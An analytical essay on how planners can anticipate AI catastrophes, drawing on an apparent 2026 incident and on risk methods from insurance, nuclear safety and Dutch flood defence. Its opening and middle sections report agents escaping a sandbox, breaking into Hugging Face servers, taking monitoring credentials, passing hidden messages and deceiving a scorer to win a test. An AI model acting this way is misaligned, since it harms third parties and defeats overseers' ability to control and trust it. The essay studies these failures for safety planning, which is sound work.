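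On 28 May 2026, when agents were already using the message board, OpenAI (2026) announced a second framework, which covered loss of control among other risks. On 1 July one of its engineers told a conference that models might attack their sandbox "in an overzealous fashion" while trying to help. The agents left the sandbox through a service that OpenAI had deliberately connected to it. The Stack, which reported the talk, pointed out that the sandbox's design was not the problem.

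The research organisation Epoch AI concluded afterwards that people could have predicted an attack of this general kind, though hardly its details. According to The Decoder, Epoch based this on several independent tests, including some by the UK AI Security Institute. The tests had shown that advanced models with their safeguards off could find and exploit flaws in real software.

The July breach therefore counts against scenario planning as OpenAI practised it. Its planners had imagined an agent getting around its safeguards, but they concentrated on a model's release and overlooked how much harm it could do during testing. They would have needed to connect each imagined failure to a safeguard and a stage of development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* now argues that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement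 learning run, but acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

### Do failures appear while they are still small?

The case for learning from AI incidents depends on a continuity hypothesis, the idea that dangerous abilities grow gradually enough for early failures to resemble later ones on a smaller scale. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI used this idea to defend iterative deployment, its policy of releasing increasingly capable models and learning from each one. The company had once expected a sudden jump to human-level AI, but it came to expect a series of steps and reasoned that the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one.

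Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect people to give AI systems consequential work only after the systems have proved reliable on less important tasks. A system that badly misinterpreted its instructions would fail on those tasks first, while the damage was small. They accept that some leading models have already shown deceptive behaviour in tests, but regard this as an engineering problem for developers to work on before and after release.

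Events in the months before July partly support them, because nearly everything that alarmed people in July had already appeared in a milder form. By May 2026 METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents had escaped from sandboxes, and some had tried to hide what they had done.

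But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also assumes that people control how much access an AI system has. OpenAI's agents took access to Hugging Face's servers without anyone deciding that they were reliable enough to have it. They did so during a test, the stage that is supposed to show whether a system is ready for important work.

An agent's ability can also grow smoothly while the harm it causes rises abruptly. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and the agent has the same independent chance of completing each one. The table shows how often it would get at least halfway and how often it would finish.

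| Chance of completing each step | At least five steps | All ten steps | Half-finished or better, per finished attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 32 |
| 70% | 17% | 2.8% | 6 |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 1.7 |

When the agent's chance of success at each step rises from 50 to 90 per cent, completed attacks become about 350 times as common. A planner who counted only completed attacks would see almost none and then a great many, so counting partial attacks as well would give much earlier warning. But the warning gets shorter as agents improve, because fewer attacks stop partway for each one that succeeds.

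David Robinson, a critic of learning by trial and error in AI, says that it guarantees failures of growing scale. His reasoning is presumably that if developers learn about each kind of failure only when it happens, they discover each new kind in the larger models they have by then. Suppose there are ten kinds of failure, and every four months one comes to light and the harm a failure can do doubles. The tenth could then do 512 times as much harm as the first, even if every repair works.

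"Guarantees" is too strong, though, because safeguards can improve too. The September escape did far less harm than the July breach, and OpenAI recognised it in minutes, compared with more than a week in July. Failures grow only if the models' ability to do harm increases faster than the developer's ability to find and contain it. Robinson's point is most convincing for kinds of failure that existing monitoring doesn't cover.

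AI developers also have a problem that boiler makers didn't, because AI systems learn from the tests too. Axios reports that some of OpenAI's models received rewards in training after exploiting parts of their environment in unintended ways. One of them copied the answer from a program it was supposed to recreate and earned a reward for completing the task. OpenAI acknowledged that this can reinforce the behaviour. If a developer doesn't notice such a failure, training may strengthen the behaviour without the developer getting any warning from it.

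In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments. She said that agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for new holes if they have the same motives. She wants developers to find out how to train models that aren't motivated to cheat. Such training would also work against routes that nobody had listed, but testers would find it harder to check that it had worked than to check that a connection was closed.

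### Will people understand the warnings?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) expect that any warnings will come from weaker systems and that people will misread them. The first claim is true almost by definition, because people can only study failures of systems that either couldn't kill everyone or didn't try. Those failures are useful warnings only if they resemble future ones closely enough for people to learn the right lesson.

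People misread the July breach at first. OpenAI initially said the agents had become fixated on solving the security test, and many reports said they had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers. But METR found that the agents had worked out a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept it. According to Forlini, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it.

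The two explanations call for different repairs. If agents want the answers, as the early explanation held, a developer can put the answers out of reach. That would not have removed the July agents' reason to attack, because they could already produce answers that looked right and would still have had a motive to deceive the scorer.

The correction came on 26 August, five weeks after OpenAI accepted responsibility. It depended on OpenAI letting three investigators into its offices for six days. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators needed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse the records, because doing it by hand in the time available was "completely infeasible". They didn't notice the model lying, but weren't confident they would have. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, saw no strong reason to suspect sabotage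 this time but expected that to change.

In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said the AI analysis was often "very credulous" about the agents' own reasoning. So Yudkowsky and Soares have a point, and human complacency is not the only reason. As incidents involve more agents and more complicated plans, investigators will depend more on AI to explain them, and mistaken or dishonest explanations will be harder to detect.

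Their prediction fits the events after July less well. OpenAI called the breach a warning shot, paused some training and changed how it monitored its models. These measures may not be enough, but they show that a company can respond seriously to a failure by a system too weak to cause a catastrophe.

Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the July incident might be the last major warning. According to Mother Jones, she also said that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Nobody has a way to measure that distance, and the agents were still running on OpenAI's computers and pursuing a test score. But they cooperated and concealed what they were doing, which would both be useful in a takeover, and planners no longer have to assume that agents could do either. A small warning followed in September, but it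 doesn't settle whether another major one will come in time.

### Waiting for evidence of harm

Governments have to decide how much evidence they need before they restrict AI development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for governments by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act early may commit themselves to measures that don't work, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

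In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill partly because he thought it wasn't based on an empirical analysis of how the technology was developing. His objection has some merit. A rule based on imagined dangers may require expensive tests for something that never happens and overlook the real problem, as OpenAI's framework overlooked internal testing.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell agree that evidence should guide policy but object to requiring strong evidence before any regulation. They point out that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation. They also argue that the available evidence is biased, because measurable harms that have happened before are easier to study and because AI companies control much of the information. They therefore want governments to begin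 with rules that produce evidence, such as requiring companies to assess risks and report incidents.

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science*, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) are more favourable to evidence-based policy but reach similar conclusions about what governments should do first. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about safety, protect independent researchers and monitor harms after release.

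It is harder to agree on what to do while the evidence is still coming in. How early a regulator could have acted on the July breach depended on what it accepted as evidence. Proof of harm to an outside organisation was not available from this sequence of events until 11 July, when the harm had begun. A regulator that accepted precursors could have ordered an investigation based on OpenAI's observations in May, if OpenAI had reported them.

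Acting on precursors means stopping some tests that would have ended harmlessly. Suppose one in 20 alerts like the one in June leads to a serious breach. If stopping and investigating a test costs $1 million, a company spends $20 million for each breach it prevents. That is worthwhile if a breach costs $100 million, but not if it costs $5 million. A company can make this decision without being certain about any one alert, but it needs some idea of how often alerts lead to harm, and the public record can't yet provide that.

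A company that acts early may also fall behind competitors that don't. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). By the end of November, OpenAI was proposing shared standards under which developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold would focus on whether people could still monitor the models. Requiring evidence of safety in advance is stricter than releasing a model and learning from its failures.

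### Gaps in the record

Any list of AI incidents is incomplete. Some incidents go unnoticed because nobody is monitoring the system or because the agents hide what they do. Others are known only to the company involved. In June one of OpenAI's agents bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for health statistics, but TechSpot reports that the authorities didn't hear about it until September. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. An outsider counting incidents from the news in June would have missed most of this.

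Even a thorough investigation may cover only part of an incident. The agents' activity lasted about two months, but OpenAI asked METR to focus on one week. METR has called for companies to log such incidents systematically and for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious ones.

Suhas Subramanyam, a member of the US Congress, complained in The Indian Express that reporting AI incidents was still voluntary. That is broadly true at the federal level, but California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state. As passed in 2025, the law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that escaped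 and did nothing could fall outside both provisions, though planners need to know about such precursors.

Missing reports can also create false trends. If companies record 10 per cent of 1,000 incidents one year and 50 per cent of 600 the next, the recorded number rises from 100 to 300 while the real number falls by 40 per cent. The company that looks hardest for incidents may appear to be the least safe. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely heavily on news reports, so they are a better record of which incidents attracted attention than of how often incidents happened. They also rarely include the number of tasks that agents completed without incident, which planners would need to calculate an incident rate.

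Two separate searches can give a rough idea of how much is missing. Suppose a company logs 60 incidents over a period, outside reviewers find 20 in the same records, and five appear on both lists. The company had found a quarter of the reviewers' incidents. If it found the same share of all incidents, the total would be

60 × 20 / 5 = 240

The two lists together contain 75 incidents, so about 165 would still be missing. The estimate assumes that finding an incident in one search doesn't make it more likely to turn up in the other. Real searches tend to find the same obvious incidents, which makes the estimate too low. Incidents that agents had hidden from both the company and the reviewers would put it even further below the true number.

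## How can planners find failures that have not happened yet?

Planners can find failures that have not happened yet by imagining how a near miss could have gone worse. In July 2017, an airline pilot descending into San Francisco pulled up at the last second and avoided what would have been the worst disaster in aviation history, according to *What if?* (2017), a statement from the insurance market Lloyd's. Insurance News reports that hundreds of people would have died if the pilot had pulled up five seconds later. Planners who counted only deaths would overlook the flight because nobody died. If they imagine the pilot reacting five seconds later, they find a catastrophe that has never happened, and they have to invent very little to do so.

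### Changing a real incident for the worse

In *Downward Counterfactuals* (2025), Gordon Woo defines a downward counterfactual as a thought about the past in which things turned for the worse. Woo, a catastrophe specialist at the risk-modelling company RMS, brought the idea from psychology into risk analysis. After a loss that surprises insurers, people usually ask how they could have prevented or reduced it. Lloyd's recommends in *Reimagining History* (2017) that they also ask how it could have been worse. For example, the wind could have blown onshore during the Fukushima accident. RMS's own *Reimagining History* (2017) gives the example of the WannaCry ransomware, which spread in May 2017, two months after Microsoft released a patch. If it had spread before the patch, the worldwide loss might have been about ten times as high.

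To use the method, a planner writes down the incident as a sequence of events and marks what limited the harm at each point. They then replace one of these limits with something worse that could realistically have happened and work out what would have followed. Precursor analysis does something similar for nuclear plants, but it needs a numerical model of the plant, and AI developers have no equivalent.

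Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into 40 servers at a software company, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Staff discover the break-in after three days and restore everything from backups. A planner could change three details of this scenario.

The same actions by the agent could do more harm if the target were a hospital. The software company lost three days of work, but a hospital without its computers has to cancel operations and send ambulances elsewhere. The AI developer can't do much about that once the agent has escaped, so the hospital needs its own way to work without the affected systems.

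Slower detection could do disproportionate harm. If the company keeps backups for ten days and staff find the agent after two weeks, every backup dates from after the break-in and may contain the agent's changes. Detection takes less than five times as long, but the company may have lost its only means of recovery. *Downward counterfactual analysis of multi-risk cascades* describes a similar effect in natural disasters, where a small change can push a system past a tipping point and set off further losses.

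A more capable model might do in six hours what the original agent did in three days. Staff who take a day to respond would have stopped the original agent early, but they would reach the new one 18 hours after it had finished.

If each of these changes independently has a 10 per cent chance of being present in the next similar incident, the chance of at least one is 27 per cent and the chance of all three is 0.1 per cent. The changes are probably not independent, though. A more capable agent may both act faster and hide better, which would make fast action and slow detection more likely to occur together.

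The method's main weakness is that it stays close to events that have already happened. A planner who starts with an AI system's escape and changes the details is still imagining an escape, and is unlikely to think of a system that stays where it should but gives slightly wrong medical advice to millions of people. In *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* (2019), Woo notes that analysts already add imagined extreme events to short historical records, and that the results have been poor for many hazards. In *Reimagining the History of Extreme Events* (2022), he also acknowledges that Taleb doubted anyone could find an algorithm for discovering disasters that nobody had recognised.

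### Choosing which incidents to learn from

A company launching a new product has no incidents of its own to alter, so it has to use other people's. In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) studied how to choose them by asking when a failure in one setting is useful evidence about a product in another. They collected 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, a public record of AI failures and controversies, and 10,443 AI products from Product Hunt, a website where companies announce new products.

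The researchers described every product and incident by eight features, such as the type of technology, the field of use and the number of people it serves. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then rated the relevance of 50,000 product-incident pairs, and the researchers trained a ranking program to reproduce its ratings. The program used both matching features and the similarity of the written descriptions. For comparison, a simpler program used only the descriptions.

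For 50 products left out of the training, GPT-4o compared the two programs' recommendations without being told which program had made them. It chose the feature-based program's recommendations in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2 per cent). For a digital wallet, the feature-based program suggested an incident in which users of a chatbot could see other people's private conversations and account details. The simpler program suggested a dispute about the images used to train an image generator. The chatbot and the wallet do different jobs, but both hold private information that a fault could expose.

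The feature-based program did almost as well on products from the following 20 months, winning 85.3 per cent of 150 comparisons. The mix of products had changed a lot by then, with autonomous agents rising from 1 to 18 per cent of the total.

Tang and colleagues also asked 21 people familiar with AI to assess a product's risks before and after using the system. Based on their comments, the researchers added 13 features, including the cause of the failure, the safeguards already present and the kinds of people affected. A match in technology had counted most in the original program, but in the new one it ranked third and the deployment setting narrowly ranked first. A planner worried about an AI system in a hospital might therefore learn more from another hospital's software failure than from a different use of the same model.

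The expanded program won 91.4 per cent of its comparisons, but this doesn't show it was better than the original, because the researchers had also used comments from the same 21 people to change the judging criteria. Those people rated their own risk plans more highly after using the system, but the study had no control group, and a second attempt might have improved the plans anyway.

A larger problem is that GPT-4o both supplied the training ratings and judged the results. A human rater agreed with it in 43 of 50 sampled comparisons, but the study measured whether an incident seemed relevant, not whether the failure happened again. A stronger test would rank the incidents known in 2024 for each new product, wait two years and count how many of the highest-ranked failures had occurred. Even a program that passed this test could only recommend failures that somebody had already recorded.

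### Starting from the losses

Planners can avoid depending on past incidents by starting with the outcomes they can't accept. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analysts treat an accident as a failure to keep a system under control. A system can cause harm even when every part works as designed, because the parts can interact badly.

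*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to an AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company and might try to steal the company's code. The paper noted that the leading developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, expert discussions and forecasts, but no systematic way of finding hazards.

The analysis has four stages. The analyst first lists the losses, such as stolen code, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that will cause a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. The analyst turns each hazard into a rule against it. For example, if the hazard is that the agent sends confidential data outside the company, the rule is that it must not do so.

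The analyst then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. It includes people and organisations as well as software, with the commands that each controller gives and the information that comes back. In the third stage, the analyst takes each command and looks for four ways it could become unsafe. For a command to shut down the agent, Mylius found possibilities like these:

| What goes wrong with the command | Example |
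|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | Staff leave the agent running while it copies code out of the company |
| Somebody gives it when it does harm | Staff stop an agent that has done nothing wrong, and researchers lose work |
| It comes at the wrong time | Staff stop the agent after it has sent the code |
| It lasts for the wrong time | Staff keep the agent switched off long after fixing the problem |

Finally, the analyst works out what could cause each unsafe command. For a late shutdown like the one after OpenAI's September escape, possible causes include an automatic control that fails, a reviewer who lacks the authority to stop the run, and two people who each expect the other to stop it.

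One possibility that Mylius listed was an agent using ordinary file storage to keep information after the system had erased its memory. Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents were leaving each other messages in a service for downloading software. In both cases, an agent uses a permitted storage system to carry information that its controllers meant to block. Mylius's analysis shows that someone could find the weakness by going through each part's permitted actions, without waiting for an agent to exploit it. It wasn't quite a successful prediction, because it covered a different set-up and produced many other possibilities.

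A pilot study at Google also offers some evidence from ordinary software. Two engineers working part-time needed only five months to find defects in a Google system. According to the study, doing the analysis earlier would probably have allowed Google to prevent at least four major incidents. That number may be too high, because Google was judging its own system in hindsight.

STPA can still miss a failure if the diagram is wrong. For example, an analyst who draws only the connections that engineers intended may leave out one that an agent creates. STPA also doesn't give probabilities, so a team may identify hundreds of unsafe commands with no obvious order in which to deal with them. Mylius recommends using it alongside capability thresholds and model tests, partly to check for what those methods miss.

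In reverse stress testing, planners start with the worst outcome and work backwards to the conditions that would produce it. British regulators began requiring it of banks after the 2008 financial crisis. In an ordinary stress test, a bank assumes a recession and calculates whether it would survive. In a reverse test, the bank assumes that it has failed, finds the combinations of losses and withdrawals that could have caused the failure, and judges whether any of them could really happen.

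The American supervisor of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could have used a reverse stress test to look for the fall in house prices that would ruin the two companies. It might have found one that didn't seem far-fetched. However, its model underestimated defaults, so a reverse test using the same model would have overestimated the fall needed to ruin them.

For an AI agent, the calculation can produce a deadline. A hospital group decides that it could no longer treat emergencies if it lost 100 servers. If an agent starts with one server and doubles its total every hour, it reaches 100 after

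log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 hours

The hospital or the developer therefore has about six and a half hours to notice the agent and stop it. If a more capable agent doubles its total every 20 minutes, they have only about two hours and 10 minutes. OpenAI's response to the September escape took about two hours and 50 minutes, which would have been fast enough to stop the slower agent but not the faster one. These growth rates are invented, but a planner can replace them with measured ones to see which safeguards would be too slow.

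The planner still has to know in advance what ruin would look like. A hospital that defines ruin as losing 100 servers won't look for an AI agent that changes drug doses on a single server. There may also be many routes to the same ruin, and a team that finds one believable route may stop looking for others.

### Putting figures on imagined catastrophes

A planner who has used these methods will have a long list of possible failures and too little money to prepare for all of them. Carpenter and colleagues propose a routine of stories and underwriters that would attach figures to such a list. Each story moves an event from the unimagined group into the imagined one. The underwriters then produce figures for that event, which the agency adds to the estimates for events that have already happened.

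They compare this combined estimate with that of an analyst who relies on history. The analyst may hear of some imagined dangers by chance, so π stands for the share that they take into account. If λ is the underwriters' estimate of how often an imagined catastrophe happens each year, and ξ is their estimate of the average loss, the difference between the two estimates of the yearly loss is

(π − 1) × λ × ξ

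With a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $50 billion loss, the underwriters expect an average loss of $500 million a year. If the other analyst counts only a fifth of this risk, they expect $100 million. They will also underestimate how much losses vary from year to year. If every such catastrophe cost exactly $50 billion, the standard deviation would be about $5 billion a year, but the analyst would estimate about $2.2 billion.

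Carpenter and colleagues call the difference a bias, but they measure it against the underwriters' estimate, which may be wrong. If the true chance of the catastrophe is only 0.1 per cent a year, the true average loss is $50 million. The analyst who relied mostly on history is then off by $50 million and the underwriters by $450 million. The model excludes this result because Carpenter and colleagues assume that the history-based analyst can't estimate imagined risks better than the underwriters can.

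They allow for mistakes in the estimated losses but assume that these average out to zero, which makes the combined estimate less precise but not too high or too low overall. That would be reasonable if some underwriters were too worried and others too relaxed. If they had all read the same frightening story, their estimates would probably tend to be too high, and there would be no real losses to correct them.

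Separating the writers from the underwriters is meant to limit this problem. A writer can describe the end of the world, and the underwriters can reply that it has almost no chance of happening. In the model, this works if the underwriters become more sceptical as the stories become more extreme. If they become more frightened instead, their estimate could lead a regulator to ban a technology that is safe enough. Carpenter and colleagues find that such a ban is more likely in the early rounds, when few other estimates can balance an exaggerated one.

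The early rounds also bring the largest gains, because outside analysts may gradually learn about the same dangers on their own. The proposed rule is to continue as long as another round is worth more than the resources it takes. A round is valuable partly because it helps planners find places to intervene. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to design a poison and releases it on a subway. The authorities could stop that attack at the request to the AI system, in the laboratory or at the station, but an AI developer would see only the request.

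Carpenter and colleagues think they could adapt the model to catastrophes that come in clusters. They also note that an AI system that wanted to cause harm could read the published stories and choose something nobody had described. Some stories might therefore have to stay secret, but then fewer people could learn from them or point out their mistakes.

### Guarding against the wrong plot

Writers also tend to invent disasters that resemble the ones they already know. Carpenter and colleagues accept this, but argue that even biased speculation is better than none if it produces new scenarios. The security expert Bruce Schneier was more sceptical of such stories. In his 2005 Wired essay *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots*, he objected that officials were defending against particular plots. He argued that if a country spends billions protecting its subways and terrorists bomb a bus instead, the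 money is wasted. He preferred spending on intelligence, investigation and emergency response, which help whatever the terrorists choose.

Adding detail to a scenario makes the problem worse. The Atlanta car-bomb exercise specified even the time of day and the wind direction. Each detail makes the attack easier to picture but less likely to happen as described. A planner who forgets this may give a vivid plot far more money than its probability justifies.

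The insurers in the Atlanta exercise needed those details to calculate their losses, and nobody was asking them to guard the corner. Schneier's objection is therefore strongest against planners who design a safeguard around a single scenario. They could instead test each proposed safeguard against a whole set of scenarios. If the set contains 20 equally likely and equally harmful scenarios, a safeguard that completely prevents one of them removes 5 per cent of the expected harm, while one that prevents a quarter of the harm in every scenario removes 25 per cent. The safeguard against a single scenario may remove almost none of the harm if an attacker can see it and switch to another scenario.

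Some specific defences are still worth having. Schneier himself has praised the reinforced cockpit doors that airlines fitted after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The doors were a response to one plot, but they protect the controls against anyone who tries to force their way in, whatever their weapon or motive.

### Safeguards that need no named cause

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took the more general approach after Fukushima. In March 2012 it ordered reactor operators to prepare for an outside event that cut off ordinary electrical power and normal access to cooling water for every reactor at a site simultaneously. Operators didn't have to predict which event would cause this. They rely first on equipment already installed in the plant, such as batteries, then on portable pumps and generators kept at the site, and finally on equipment from elsewhere, including two shared national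 depots.

Planners can prepare this way because many different disasters stop the same few things from working. A flood, an earthquake and an accident that nobody has imagined could all leave a reactor without cooling. But the cause still matters when operators decide where to store portable equipment, because the equipment has to survive the event that disables the plant. A portable pump stored in one of Fukushima Daiichi's flooded basements would have failed along with the generators there.

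Planners could begin by asking what people would need if they could no longer trust, stop or use an AI model. In *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, Tegan Maharaj suggests several answers, including human backups for work that AI does, physical and online zones without AI, warning systems, quarantine procedures and regular drills. Most of these would be useful whether the trouble came from a software fault, a criminal or the model itself.

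Maharaj also includes off switches, but doubts that they would work without backups, because switching off a valuable system would cost too much. If the hospital's staff can book operations and check prescriptions without AI, the managers can shut down a suspicious system within minutes. If nobody remembers how, the managers have a strong reason to wait for more evidence. The hospital could test whether its staff can work without the system by switching it off for a day.

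Scenarios can help planners find these general safeguards. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes three hypothetical emergencies for the US government: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign power stealing a model, and users getting round a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each one, the paper examines how officials would detect the threat, what they could do about it and where the gaps are. Most of its recommendations would help in all three emergencies, including a hotline staffed by specialists, auditors inside AI companies, emergency drills and response plans with agreed triggers.

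The comparison with nuclear power has a serious limit, because an AI agent, unlike a flood, might deliberately disable the safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents obtained login details for a security-monitoring tool, so an agent may be able to reach a safeguard as well as the system it protects. The AI equivalent of placing a generator above flood level is to keep the means of stopping a model, the records of its actions and the backups where the model can't reach them, even with an employee's password.

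General safeguards also fail against some harms. OpenAI's new stop control would not stop a copy of a model running on someone else's computers. A hospital that can work on paper for three days could withstand an agent that shuts down its computers for two days, but not an agent that has been altering patients' prescriptions for a month.

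## How conservative should a worst case be?

On 1 February 1953, a North Sea storm broke through the dikes of the south-western Netherlands in 67 places. The flood killed more than 1,800 people, covered over 150,000 hectares and cost the country 1.5 to 2 billion guilders. Until a few decades earlier, Dutch engineers had built each dike to withstand the highest flood recorded there. They had since begun to study how often floods reached different heights, but nobody had decided how safe the dikes should be. In 1953 the water rose far above any previously recorded flood.

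The Dutch government set up a committee of engineers, which asked mathematicians how high the new dikes should be. In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, van Dantzig (1956) used fifty years of high-tide records from Hook of Holland, which showed that each extra centimetre of dike height reduced the chance of a flood by a constant proportion. Nothing in the data suggested an upper limit to the tides, so no dike could be high enough to rule out a flood. He therefore looked for the height that minimised the cost of building plus the expected cost of future floods.

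### The height that costs least

Suppose that raising a dike by a metre costs k, the sea now has a yearly chance p of overtopping it, and a flood destroys property worth V. If the dike is x metres higher, the yearly chance of a flood falls to p × e^(−ax), where a measures how quickly high floods become rare. To cover all future losses with money invested today at a discount rate d, the government has to set aside one year's expected loss divided by d. The total cost is

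kx + p × V × e^(−ax) / d

plus a fixed starting cost that doesn't affect the best height. More height is worth building until the last centimetre costs as much as it saves, which happens when

x = (1/a) × ln(a × p × V / (d × k))

Van Dantzig's cautious values were 2.6 per metre for a, 0.0038 for p (one flood in about 260 years), 10 billion guilders for V, 42 million guilders per metre for k, and 2 per cent for d after allowing for economic growth. The quantity inside the logarithm is about 118, so the dike should be 1.83 metres higher. The yearly chance of a flood would then be about one in 31,000.

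Because of the logarithm, large errors in estimating the damage have little effect on the calculated dike height. Planners who underestimated the damage by a factor of ten would build 89 centimetres too low. Van Dantzig considered doubling V to account for the people a flood would kill. He thought this valued each life far above any sum that society would accept as a general rule, yet it added only (ln 2)/a, or 27 centimetres, to the height. He left the final multiplier to the authorities because it couldn't be derived mathematically.

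This tolerance for error depends on floods having a thin tail. If the tail were heavy, with the chance of a flood higher than h falling as h^(−b), the best height would be proportional to V^(1/(b + 1)). With b at 1.5, doubling V would raise the best height by 32 per cent, or almost two metres on a six-metre dike. Underestimating the damage tenfold would mean building to two-fifths of the right height. Planners who don't know which kind of tail they face can't assume that a rough estimate of the damage is good enough.

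TU Delft's *Optimization Example* works through the committee's values for South Holland, which give a best height of 5.83 metres and a flood chance of one in 125,000 a year. In later political discussions, the Dutch chose a design water level with a yearly chance of one in 10,000. By the same formula, that level is about 83 centimetres lower.

Both figures covered only water coming over the top. A dike can also fail because the soil in or beneath it gives way. When Dutch analysts later included such failures in their estimates, they found that river dikes designed for a one-in-1,250 water level often had about a one-in-100 chance of failing each year. Raising such a dike enough to halve the chance of overtopping would have lowered the total only from 1 per cent to 0.96 per cent. Since 2017, Dutch standards have limited the chance of flooding itself.

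Economic growth causes another problem. In *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, Eijgenraam calls van Dantzig's solution "both incomplete and wrong" because it returns to the same flood probability after every round of dike building. If the property behind a dike doubles in value, the same probability means twice the expected loss. According to *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* (2009), the flood probability has to keep falling in a growing economy.

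### How caution adds up

Van Dantzig knew his constants only roughly, so he first gave each one its most unfavourable realistic value. He assumed the dikes would sink by a metre a century and doubled the damage to cover lives and other losses, which gave a height of 6.73 metres. He thought this rather pessimistic, since several more reasonable combinations gave about 6 metres. The extra 73 centimetres would have cost about 31 million guilders and made a flood nearly seven times less likely. The Dutch could afford to be pessimistic about every constant at once because a modest increase in height reduced the chance of a flood so much.

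Caution has greater drawbacks when an estimate multiplies several uncertain numbers. Suppose a planner estimates the harm from an escaped AI agent by multiplying the number of systems it reaches, the hours before someone stops it, and the cost per system per hour. The three numbers are independent and equally uncertain, and each is lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. To be safe, the planner uses the 95th percentile of each number, the value that number has only a 5 per cent chance of exceeding.

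On the logarithmic scale, a 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so three factors set at that level add up to 4.93 of one factor's standard deviations. Because high and low values partly cancel, the standard deviation of the product is only √3, or 1.73, times that of one factor. The planner's estimate is therefore 4.93 / 1.73 = 2.85 standard deviations above the middle, which is about the 99.8th percentile. With five factors, it is about the 99.99th. A planner who meant to accept a one-in-20 chance of being too low has accepted one in 460 with three factors, and one in 8,500 with five.

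Multiplying several high estimates together exaggerates the harm, an effect that *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) calls "creeping safety". The size of the exaggeration depends on how uncertain the factors are. If five factors each have a 95th percentile three times their middle value, multiplying those percentiles gives 243 times the middle estimate of the harm. The real 95th percentile of the product is only about 12 times the middle estimate.

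If the factors rise and fall together, a high value of one is less often offset by a low value of another. For example, a more capable agent might reach more systems and also hide for longer. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of logarithms, the estimate from three factors falls to about the 98th percentile, and with perfect correlation it is exactly the 95th. A planner who replaces the cautious values with a computer simulation can therefore make the opposite mistake and underestimate the worst case. *Conservative Uncertainty Propagation in Environmental Risk Assessments* (1995) warns that simulations can be too optimistic when analysts don't know how the variables are correlated.

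### Does hidden caution make people safer?

In the 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated cancer risks by choosing a cautious assumption at nearly every step. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986), in *The Perils of Prudence*, argued that this could leave the public less safe. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and assessors double the expected value of each, their estimate is 32 times the expected risk. The officials who decided what to regulate usually saw only the final number, and few realised how cautious it was.

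Conservative estimates can put risks in the wrong order if they exaggerate some risks more than others. Suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but assessors overestimate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A, and a regulator may ban B and leave people using A. Nichols and Zeckhauser thought this was most likely to happen when one risk was much more uncertain than another, because there was more room to exaggerate the uncertain one.

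They wanted assessors to report the range of estimates with a probability for each, and officials to act on the average. If there is a 90 per cent chance that a chemical causes one cancer per 100,000 people and a 10 per cent chance that it causes ten, the average is 1.9 per 100,000. A society that particularly fears cancer could spend more to prevent each case without inflating the number of cases. They also feared that officials who learned the figures were inflated would begin to ignore them.

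Finkel (1989), in *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative*, replied that critics who pointed to exaggerated risks overlooked the factors that assessors left out. Assessors often ignored indirect exposure, such as breathing in chemicals from hot water in the shower, and assumed that people vary as little in their sensitivity as inbred laboratory rats. Caution elsewhere in the calculation might make up for this. Researchers could compare predictions from animals with the actual effect on people for about two dozen substances, and one group found that the cautious methods agreed with the human data fairly well on average.

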